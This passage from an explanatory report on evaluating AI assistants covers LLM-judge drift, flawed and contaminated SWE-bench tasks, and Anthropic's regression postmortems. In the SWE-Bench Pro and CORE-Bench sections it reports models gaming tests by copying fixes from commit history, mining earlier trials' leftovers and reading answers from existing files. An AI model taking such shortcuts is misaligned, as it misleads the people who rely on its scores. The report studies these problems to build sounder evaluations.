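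The average score of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval was −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance, and the paper's title overstates this result. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is stronger. Agreement between a person's two ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. The weight people gave to each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, did not change significantly. However, the researchers had fixed that list, so nobody could add a quality as EvalGen's users added criteria.

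Zhang and colleagues also tuned an LLM judge to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the unchanged idea had gained 0.44. After they subtracted each person's change on that idea, the difference was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero. The shop could likewise mistake a change in its graders for an improvement in its assistant if staff grade January's assistant in January and June's assistant in June. Mixing some unmarked January conversations into the June batch would show how much the graders' scoring had changed.

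If criteria come partly from the outputs, software might extract them directly. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a system built on this idea. A language model compares pairs of records, such as descriptions of two patients, and gives its reasons. Attune turns the reasons into criteria and finds the scores that conflict least with the comparisons. The user can then correct the criteria, the scoring rules or individual scores.

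Most of the eight experts added or deleted a few criteria at the start and rarely went back to them. Their criteria didn't seem to drift endlessly, but each expert had only 35 to 40 minutes and may have trusted the list because it looked plausible.

The technical tests give some support to writing standards down first. On 86 simulated emergency patients, Attune matched the clinicians' scores 60% of the time when it worked from the records alone, and 86% when the researchers also gave it the dataset's written scoring rules. The rules helped an ordinary prompt even more, raising its agreement from 36% to 78%. They helped much less in judging how well products matched a search, adding 2 percentage points for the prompt and 6 for Attune. Written rules seem to help most where a field already has a settled standard. Chopra and colleagues note that Attune can find only criteria that show up in the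 records. If none of the shop's conversations contains a double refund, Attune will not suggest a rule against one.

### Whether to write the tests first

Practitioners disagree about how much of this work to do in advance. Anthropic's guide recommends writing tests for planned abilities before the product has them. *AI Evals*, a set of questions and answers on hamel.dev from Husain and Shankar's course, recommends starting with failures that somebody has already seen. Shankar is the lead author of the EvalGen study and a co-author of the Attune study, so the course is not independent support for criteria drift.

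Its central method is error analysis, which takes up most of the evaluation time on Husain's projects. A reviewer who knows the users gathers about 100 varied conversations, including tool calls, and writes free-form notes on whatever looks wrong. Initially, the reviewer records only the first failure in each conversation, because early mistakes cause later ones. The reviewer then groups the notes into failure categories, counts them, and keeps reading until new conversations stop adding or changing categories. An AI agent can help find more examples, but only after the reviewer has annotated at least 30 conversations alone, because its guesses could bias what the reviewer notices. The team uses the counts to decide which failures to fix and which need a grader.

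hamel.dev warns that reviewers who start with a detailed rubric may check each item and overlook everything else. Its example happens to be a refunds assistant that passes requests to a human, as the policy requires. A checklist based on the policy would approve. The team might realise how frustrating this is for customers only after reading several conversations.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the advice applies to different stages of a product. Suppose the shop plans to let its assistant split a refund between a card and a gift voucher. There are no conversations to analyse yet, but the team knows what the database should contain after such a refund, so it can follow Anthropic's advice and write the code grader now. For an assistant already in use, Anthropic suggests drawing the first tasks from real failures. This is close to the advice on hamel.dev, which also accepts initial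 expectations as a starting point, provided the team expects to revise them.

The two pieces of advice do conflict over the new feature's messages. A team that followed Anthropic's advice for everything would define a good explanation of a split refund before building the feature. On hamel.dev's advice, it would first run an early version, on invented requests if necessary, and read the results before writing a detailed rubric. Defining the criteria early gives the engineers a target, but they may tune the assistant to criteria that the reviewers later abandon. Waiting avoids that, but the early version goes untested in the meantime, and 100 conversations may not include a rare and expensive failure.

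Neither source compares products built in the two ways. hamel.dev describes its own advice as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases", and Anthropic's guide also argues from experience. For the shop, it seems best to divide the requirements by whether they depend on the wording of the assistant's reply. The amount, the destination of the money and the customer's consent don't depend on it, and a mistake in any of them is costly, so the team should write tests for these first. For tone and completeness, it could write a few dated, provisional criteria and revise them after reading real replies. As the hashtag rule shows, two people can agree on the wording of a rule and disagree about what it means, so even the simple checks are worth trying on some outputs early.

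Somebody then has to choose between the readings, and hamel.dev recommends giving one domain expert the final say on quality. That would settle a disagreement like the one over Nike. Judging by the Duke ratings, the expert should also regrade some conversations from time to time.

### When the judge changes

Even after the team settles its criteria, an update to the LLM judge can change how it applies them. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) list this among the recurring threats to evaluations that use LLM judges and warn that providers may update models or retire old versions without notice, which can make earlier results impossible to reproduce.

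*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports an apparent case involving GPT-4o. An agent chose among 11 ways of answering, such as working step by step. GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one, and the program made an approach more likely to be chosen again when it won and less likely when it lost. Liu trained the agent first on text tasks and then on visual tasks described in words, and measured how much the text training changed the agent's final preferences among the approaches. Zero means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

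In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.18, and the lowest was 0.74. In June, Liu repeated them with the same procedure and the same dated version of GPT-4o, and all eight scored exactly zero. Liu says the only plausible explanation is a silent update to the model.

The evidence is too thin for that: 16 runs by one researcher on 16 tasks, with every request sent through a reseller that could have changed the model or its settings. A software fault could also produce exact zeros, because the agent's preferences would never change if the program recorded no verdicts. On 27 June, Liu ran the same version through a different reseller and again found strong effects, averaging about 1. Liu calls this a replication on the official API but writes elsewhere in the paper that nobody attempted one. The new result makes a lasting change by OpenAI less likely. Whatever the cause, a team in this position would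 still have seen its results reverse while the version name stayed the same.

The evidence is firmer in cases where the researcher knew what had changed. When Li gave the same Gemini judge stricter instructions, its average scores for assistant replies fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of five qualities, on a 0-to-1 scale. Moving to a newer Gemini version raised the scores on four of the five by 0.02 to 0.07. The second shift is small enough that a team could mistake it for a slight improvement in its product.

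The simplest precaution is to request a dated version of the judge, so that an announced upgrade doesn't change it automatically. Liu did this and the results still reversed, so the team also needs to compare the judge with human grades repeatedly, as Li proposes. The success of Li's method depends heavily on the size of the fixed human-graded set and how often the judge re-scores it. These are the numbers of runs, out of 60, in which the method caught the switch to the newer Gemini version:

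| Human-graded items | Judge re-scores one after | Caught on assistant replies | Caught on summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | every 20th product output | 4 | 4 |
| 150 | every 8th | 37 | 23 |
| 200 | every 5th | 60 | 50 |

Even with 200 items, detection typically took about 500 product outputs. Li staged the switches, and a real update could be larger or smaller.

Checking more often with an ordinary significance test isn't a good substitute. Li ran one at the 5% level after every new score, and on assistant replies it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. This happened because every check added another chance of a false alarm. Li's method uses a test designed for continuous checking. A small team could reduce the problem by comparing the judge's grades with human grades on a few set dates.

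People should supply new grades before they see the judge's verdict. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to agree with it even when it was wrong. They advise comparing individual verdicts as well as overall results. In one study they cite, automatic measures could rank systems in exactly the same order as people and still agree poorly with them on individual answers.

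Li's method depends on the human grades staying correct. If the shop's staff now want shorter apologies, a judge that follows the new instructions will disagree with the January grades and appear to have drifted. The team would have to regrade the fixed set to find out whether the judge or the standard had changed.

None of this keeps a judge available after the provider withdraws it. The notice periods that Kim reported give the team some time to run the old and new judges on the same stored outputs, compare both with human grades and adjust the new judge's instructions. Once the old judge is gone, the new one can still re-score any old outputs the team has kept, but nobody can find out how the old judge would have scored new outputs. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem because the team can keep its own copy, but the team then has to run the model itself. Dietz and colleagues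 also warn that a judge based on an outdated model may fail to recognise the strengths of newer systems.

Replacing a judge costs much less if the criteria haven't changed, because the team can test every later judge with the same human labels. hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 human-labelled examples for each failure that an LLM judge looks for. If the criteria have changed, people have to label the examples again. With five criteria, 150 examples for each and two minutes per label (all assumed), that would take the shop 25 hours, or $2,500 at its assumed rate of $100 an hour.

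## How test tasks decay: SWE-bench and its two successors

Grading only with code prevents drift caused by a judge or by changing tastes in tone, but a suite's tasks can still stop measuring what they once did. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, a public benchmark for coding agents from 2023. OpenAI helped repair it in 2024, dropped the repaired version for a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026, and withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro five months later.

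### How a bug report becomes a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where users open issues to report bugs or request features. A contributor then proposes a code change, called a pull request, often with tests to show that it works. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and automatically turned some of them into tasks.

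SWE-bench takes its tasks from accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. It includes only those where running the tests before and after the fix showed at least one going from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests. It passes if its change makes the failing tests pass and doesn't break the tests that passed before.

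Building a benchmark this way takes little work, because contributors had already written the problems, the answers and the graders. The tasks were also very hard for the models of the time, the best of which, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. But the contributors wrote each test to check one particular fix, sometimes after a long discussion that the agent can't read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. While discussing the fix, the developers decided to add a warning that the setting was deprecated, and the test checks for its exact wording. An agent would fail if it made the setting work or phrased the warning differently.

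### The repair of 2024

OpenAI and the SWE-bench researchers set out to remove such tasks. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each. The developers scored every task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were to valid solutions. A score of 2 or more from any developer removed the task. Under this strict rule, 38.3% of the tasks had issues that were too vague and 61.1% had unfair tests. In all, 68.3% were removed. About 540 tasks were left, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

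GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Removing hard tasks could also have raised the score, so OpenAI compared tasks that developers estimated would take similar amounts of time. Scores rose within these groups too, which suggests that the revision had removed broken tasks and not just hard ones.

The repair still looked good a year later. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, found 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark was invalid, or 10% if it also held for tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved.

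### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws.

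That percentage applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. The audit left out 362 tasks, so 82 is a minimum. It is still well above the estimate by Brand and Denain, who had judged tasks strictly to get an upper bound.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the issue never mentioned. In another 26, they checked for behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. One of these 26 tasks came from a pull request that fixed three issues in a mathematics library. The agent sees only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

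A task from the pylint project shows how a correct solution can fail. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a codebase. A user complained that the program ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. If a type hint marked the variable *a* as text, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

The contributor who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, and the test file imports that function by name. Suppose an agent solves the problem with a function called `read_type_hint`, or without a separate function, and its diagrams show the right label. When the test file runs, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error, so the agent fails before any test in the file checks a diagram.

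A team can easily build the same fault into a product suite. Suppose that in January the shop's assistant recorded the reason for the kettle refund as "unopened return", and an engineer copied the resulting database as the expected state. A later assistant that records "returned unopened" would fail the task, even though it refunded the correct $40.

### Answers in the training data

An agent that memorized the pylint fix during training can pass the task by using the right name. Researchers call this contamination. The model was trained on the test material, so its score partly reflects memorization. SWE-bench's code, issues and fixes were all public, and model developers train on public code.

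OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. A flawed test like this rewards memory, because an agent that works only from the issue will probably fail.

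To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, using 15 turns per task to try to draw out memorized material. OpenAI concludes that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. Gemini produced details of one issue and its exact fix from little more than the task's ID number, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized them. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the code that every agent receives. This shows that Claude remembered the project, but not necessarily the fix. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model remembered or estimate how much this raised the scores.

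### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which was designed with both problems in mind. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built its 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. They took the 731 public tasks from projects whose licences they hoped would discourage companies from training on the code. They kept another 858 tasks secret and took the remaining 276 from private code bought from startups. To avoid the pylint fault, they gave the agent a list of requirements with each task and any function names the tests needed.

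GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent lacks the added details. But the agent also learns more about what to build from the requirements, so some of the gain probably came from the tasks being easier.

The argument for Pro in February was largely that it showed less contamination. OpenAI's questioning had found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the recommendation lasted until July 2026. By then the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the tasks.

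OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could access the code and run the tests examined each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis.

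| | Audit of Verified, February 2026 | Audit of Pro, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 (public part only) |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | Agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task |
| Broken tasks found | 82 | 200 by the agents and researcher, 249 by the engineers |
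| Share of the set | 16.4% | 27.4% and 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of Pro is broken lies between the two results. OpenAI chose which Pro and Verified tasks to review in different ways, so the table doesn't show that Pro is about twice as bad as Verified. Neither audit randomly sampled the tasks left out of the review, so nobody knows how many of those are broken.

The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little and so let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers assigned this fault to 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents to 4.1%. In other tasks, the instructions contradicted the tests. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. Written requirements can prevent the pylint fault, but somebody has to keep them consistent with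 the tests.

Some models had also found answers during the test itself, without needing to remember them from training. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped Pro in mid-June because some models copied the fix from the project's commit history, its record of past changes. Anthropic saw something similar in its internal suites, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the history left by earlier trials. The shop could have the same problem if it didn't reset its test database between trials.

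OpenAI published the developers' labels from its 2024 review, but Ganhotra points out that it has not published labels for the individual tasks in its 2026 audits, so outsiders can't check the totals or use the audits to build cleaned versions of the benchmarks. Outside checks matter here because OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks.

OpenAI named no successor this time and asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a similar benchmark, with grading criteria from the maintainers of open-source projects. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) already replaces an earlier version. The highest score it lists for that version is only 54.6%, by Claude Opus 5.5, which scores 45.5% on the new one.

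### Why a score levels off

Benchmark scores may stop rising near the top for at least three reasons. The first is saturation, where the agents really can do the work. The second is contamination, which produces equally high scores without the ability. The third is that some tasks were flawed from the beginning, and these broken tasks make up most of what the agents still fail.

Those old flaws are easy to miss until agents get good at the benchmark. Suppose 16.4% of the tasks are impossible to pass. An agent that can do 20% of the sound tasks scores 16.7%, and broken tasks account for only a fifth of its failures, so someone who reads those failures will mostly find real mistakes. An agent that can do 95% of the sound tasks scores 79.4%, and broken tasks account for four fifths of its failures, so the same reading will mostly turn up bad tests.

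This happened with CORE-Bench, a HAL benchmark that gives agents the code and data from a scientific paper and asks them to reproduce its results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% a few days later. Anthropic credits bug fixes and a less restrictive harness, without saying how much each contributed. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the HAL team, reports the two effects separately. Moving the model from HAL's standard harness to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grades on eight tasks and removing a ninth then raised it to 95%. About two thirds of the increase came from the harness and the rest from fixing the tasks.

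The grading errors had been there from the start, because the benchmark accepted any answer within a range based on three runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, and tiny rounding differences counted as errors. Nobody noticed while the best agents scored about 20%. The ninth task had decayed more literally, because its code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

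All of those corrections raised the score, as one would expect when people look for errors among the failures. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also had language models search the records of successful trials and checked the flagged cases by hand. Of the benchmark's 45 tasks, 15 had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that was already in the paper's folder. The 95% may therefore be too high. OpenAI's audit of Verified could have missed similar problems, since it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

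Nadgir and colleagues repaired the benchmark, which now has 39 tasks, but it was still saturated. One agent passed every task and the next four each scored 97.4%. The researchers argue against discarding a saturated benchmark, because it can still show differences in cost, reliability and the effect of the harness. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in HAL's standard harness.

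A new model can also expose an old assumption in a grader without being more capable. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on 50 easy programming problems, with an instruction to return only code. An automatic checker ran the unaltered answers and passed 52% of the March version's but only 10% of the June version's. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which display properly in a chat window but aren't valid Python. With the marks removed, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%.

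The first version of the study reported the drop without checking whether the code itself was correct, and many readers took it as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply published soon afterwards, argued that the model's behaviour had changed, not its ability, but that a change in behaviour can still break a product. The model had failed to follow an instruction, and the 10% figure mattered for a product that runs the output directly, but a product that strips the marks first would have improved. A grader should therefore process the output the same way the product does.

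### What carries over to a private suite

The shop's 300 tasks are private, so a model provider is unlikely to have trained on them. This could change if the team posts the suite in a public repository or borrows tasks from a public benchmark.

The team can also produce much the same effect itself, through what Nadgir and colleagues call benchmark-specific adaptation. Developers run a fixed set of tasks, look at the failures, and adjust the prompts, tools and time limits until the failures go away. When the kettle task fails, an engineer at the shop might add a line to the system prompt about customers who write "sent back unopened". The task then passes, but the new line may not help a customer who writes "never took it out of the box". After a year of such edits, the score reflects performance on the 300 tasks more than on refunds in general.

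The usual protection is a set of tasks that nobody tunes against. SWE-Bench Pro keeps 858 tasks secret for this purpose, and CORE-Bench held back a separate set of papers until agents passed 80%. The shop could pick 60 of its 300 tasks at random and hide their transcripts from the engineers who write the prompts. If the assistant does much better on the other 240, the team has probably been tuning to them. But with a pass rate of about 80% and one trial per task, a gap of less than about 11 points could be chance.

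Saturation affects a product's test suite just as it affects a public benchmark. For a product it is partly good news, since tasks the assistant now passes can move to the regression suite. The team needs a rule for promoting them, because the assistant can pass a task several times in a row by luck. Suppose the shop promotes a task once the assistant passes it in eight trials out of eight. If the assistant's true pass rate on a task is 80%, it has a 17% chance of passing all eight. Requiring eight out of eight on two successive versions lowers that chance to about 3%.

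Product suites can inherit the same flaws, and a suite may have only three readers to notice them, rather than the thousands of outsiders who use a public benchmark. Anthropic's guide suggests some checks that take little effort. It recommends writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes every grader. Two experts working independently should be able to reach the same verdict on a task. If a strong model fails a task in all of a hundred trials, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than an incapable model.

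Those checks mostly catch tasks that are too strict. To find tasks that are too lenient, the shop can run an assistant that does nothing and see which tasks it passes. The HAL team mentions that τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes. A refunds suite is especially vulnerable to this error because the database should stay unchanged in every task where the right answer is a refusal.

After repairing a suite, as after rewriting one for a new policy, the team needs to rerun the current assistant on it. Suppose the assistant passes 270 of the 300 tasks, and an audit shows that 12 of the 30 failures come from broken tasks. Removing those 12 raises the score from 90% to 93.75%, although the product hasn't changed. The team should also number the versions of its suite. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that includes the results of any review, the hidden requirements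 in the tests and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, and he would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard. For the shop, a dated note beside each changed task would cover most of this.

A task is worth repairing if customers still need what it tests, as with the kettle task after the return window changed. The team can retire tasks for features it has withdrawn and tasks that depend on something outside its control that no longer exists.

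Audits like these used to be very expensive. The 2024 review of SWE-bench needed 5,097 assessments, three for each of 1,699 tasks. Assigning five engineers to every task in the public part of Pro would have required 3,655 assessments, but the filter narrowed the set to 286 tasks, which required only 1,430. OpenAI says models can now find flaws that were previously too costly to look for on this scale. If the shop paid one person $100 an hour to spend 15 minutes on each of its 300 tasks, an audit would cost $7,500. If a model first flagged 39% of the tasks, as OpenAI's filter did, and the person reviewed only those, the audit would cost about $2,900 plus the model's fees.

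When people review only the tasks that the model flags, they never see the flawed ones it misses. In the Pro audit, the agents were noticeably worse than the engineers at spotting tests that check too little, so the shop's reviewer should also read some unflagged tasks, particularly ones that always pass. One audit may also not be enough. Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of CORE-Bench tasks from other scientific fields and cut it to 24 after a careful review. When they ran more agents on those 24 and read the failures, they had to remove another five.

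## Regressions that existing tests missed: Claude in 2025 and 2026

Repairing tasks makes a suite's scores more accurate, but a regression can still reach users if it hardly changes the score or happens only in situations that no task creates. Anthropic has described six regressions in its own products, in two accounts that outsiders can check only in part. Its tests missed five of the regressions. They measured a small loss from the other, but the company misjudged whether users would accept it.

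### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers faults in the systems that run its models. Customers reach those systems through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

The longest fault began on 5 August, when some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up to accept requests of up to a million tokens. These requests got worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

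About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor answers for a whole session while most people noticed nothing.

| Fault | What users saw | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrouted requests | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September; the fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own services, and longer on Amazon's |
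| Wrong settings on one type of chip | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 25 to 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1; until 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | Lower quality, confirmed for Haiku 3.5 and suspected for two other models | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5; until 12 September for Opus 3 |

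The compiler fault was exposed when engineers removed a workaround for an earlier bug. A model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the most likely ones. In December 2024 engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second error. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the outcome, so a laboratory test could easily miss the error. Anthropic has since moved to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

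Before these faults, Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also tried the system by hand and released changes to small groups first. The company says the evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent may write a line with a stray character, see the program fail and fix it. The agent still passes the task, but the user has watched a slower and clumsier session.

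The misrouting was also too rare at first to move a score much. Suppose each trial is a single request, the normal pass rate is 80% and every misrouted request fails. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then lowers the pass rate to 80% × 0.992 = 79.36%, a drop of 0.64 points. These figures are illustrative and not Anthropic's. Misrouted requests got worse answers but did not all fail, so the real drop was probably smaller.

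At 16%, the same calculation gives a fall of 12.8 points. A suite of a few hundred tasks should detect that, but only if its requests go through the faulty routing. A suite that sends requests straight to a correctly configured server would have scored the same in the worst hour as in July. Anthropic's regular evaluations may have bypassed the faulty routing, since the company promised afterwards to run evaluations continuously on "true production systems" to catch errors like this one.

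Users noticed the problems first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected the jump with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. In an early notice, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic described a problem with Opus 4.1 that had lasted 56.5 hours. The investigation eventually found faults spread over more than a month.

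Besides continuous tests on live systems, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also built evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next regressions were in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces several weeks of complaints to three changes in Claude Code that also affected two related products. The API was unaffected, so the refunds shop would have noticed the problems only if it had built its assistant with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for making agents.

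The first change was a deliberate reduction in Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting users can adjust. Higher effort usually improves the work, but it takes longer and uses up a customer's allowance faster. With Opus 4.6 on high effort, some waits were so long that the program seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic made medium effort the default. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

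Anthropic already knew about the loss, so a more sensitive suite would not have helped. It needed to know whether users would accept slightly worse work for a shorter wait, which a pass rate doesn't measure. A small fall in the average could also hide a serious fall on the long, difficult jobs that professional engineers bring, if easy tasks were unaffected. An A/B test might have revealed the dissatisfaction earlier, although good A/B results can also mislead, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

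The second change contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. A cache of recently processed text makes each request cheaper, but the cache drops a session after a period of inactivity, which makes the next message expensive. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session in which one message after an hour's break would use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

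On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. The error made Claude Code delete it again at every later turn, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning. Claude continued to work but gradually lost the record of why it was doing what it was doing. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, and Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits unusually quickly.

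To reach this bug, a test has to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it for at least two turns, because deleting old reasoning on the first turn was intended. A suite that only opens fresh sessions will miss it, however many tasks it has. The change also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of ordinary software test, and staff did not notice the bug in everyday use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the change.

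An engineer can test for this bug by setting the program's clock forward and using a script to check that the third request after the break still contains the reasoning from the first two. This takes a single trial and doesn't require waiting an hour or measuring code quality. The refunds shop may have a similar gap, because all 300 tasks run without a pause, while a real customer might leave to look for an order number and come back after lunch.

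The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no regression, so it released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

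When engineers test many lines on many evaluations, a few scores will drop by chance. A drop in two models is less likely to be chance, but Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or the other results, so the evidence against this instruction is weaker than the evidence against the caching error. Removing the instruction was still sensible because deleting one line had little downside.

As in 2025, users alerted Anthropic to the problems. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude initially reproduced the problems. Each change had affected different people at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent. One of the most detailed came in a public analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026),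 the analysis found that Claude had begun to read fewer files before editing and to make more mistakes. Cherny replied that some of the data had probably been misread, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning.

InfoQ reports that Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and considers the symptoms a close match for Anthropic's three causes. The dates fit less well, because Laurenzo placed the shift between late February and early March, before two of the three changes and possibly before the change in effort. Some of what users noticed may therefore have had another cause, or none. InfoQ also writes that Anthropic's tests caught none of the three changes, which is wrong about the effort setting.

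### How many trials a small drop needs

A team can estimate how many trials it needs before it runs a suite. If the old version passes a share p₁ of trials and the new one p₂, the standard formula for the number of independent trials per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. To detect a fall from 80% to 77%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 trials per version. Detecting the 0.64-point fall in the misrouting example would take about 62,000 trials per version.

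These figures are again illustrations, since Anthropic published neither its pass rates nor its number of trials. It also didn't say whether its 3% drop meant three percentage points or 3% of the old score. If an 80% pass rate fell by 3% of its value, to 77.6%, a team would need about 4,500 trials per version to detect the drop.

The refunds shop runs 900 trials when it tries each of its 300 tasks three times. If those trials are treated as independent, they would reliably detect only a fall of about 5.5 points or more. Detecting a three-point drop takes 2,900 trials, which cost about $730 at the assumed 25 cents each, and the shop can afford that before an important release. It can't afford the 62,000 trials, at $15,500, needed to detect the effects of a fault as rare as the early misrouting.

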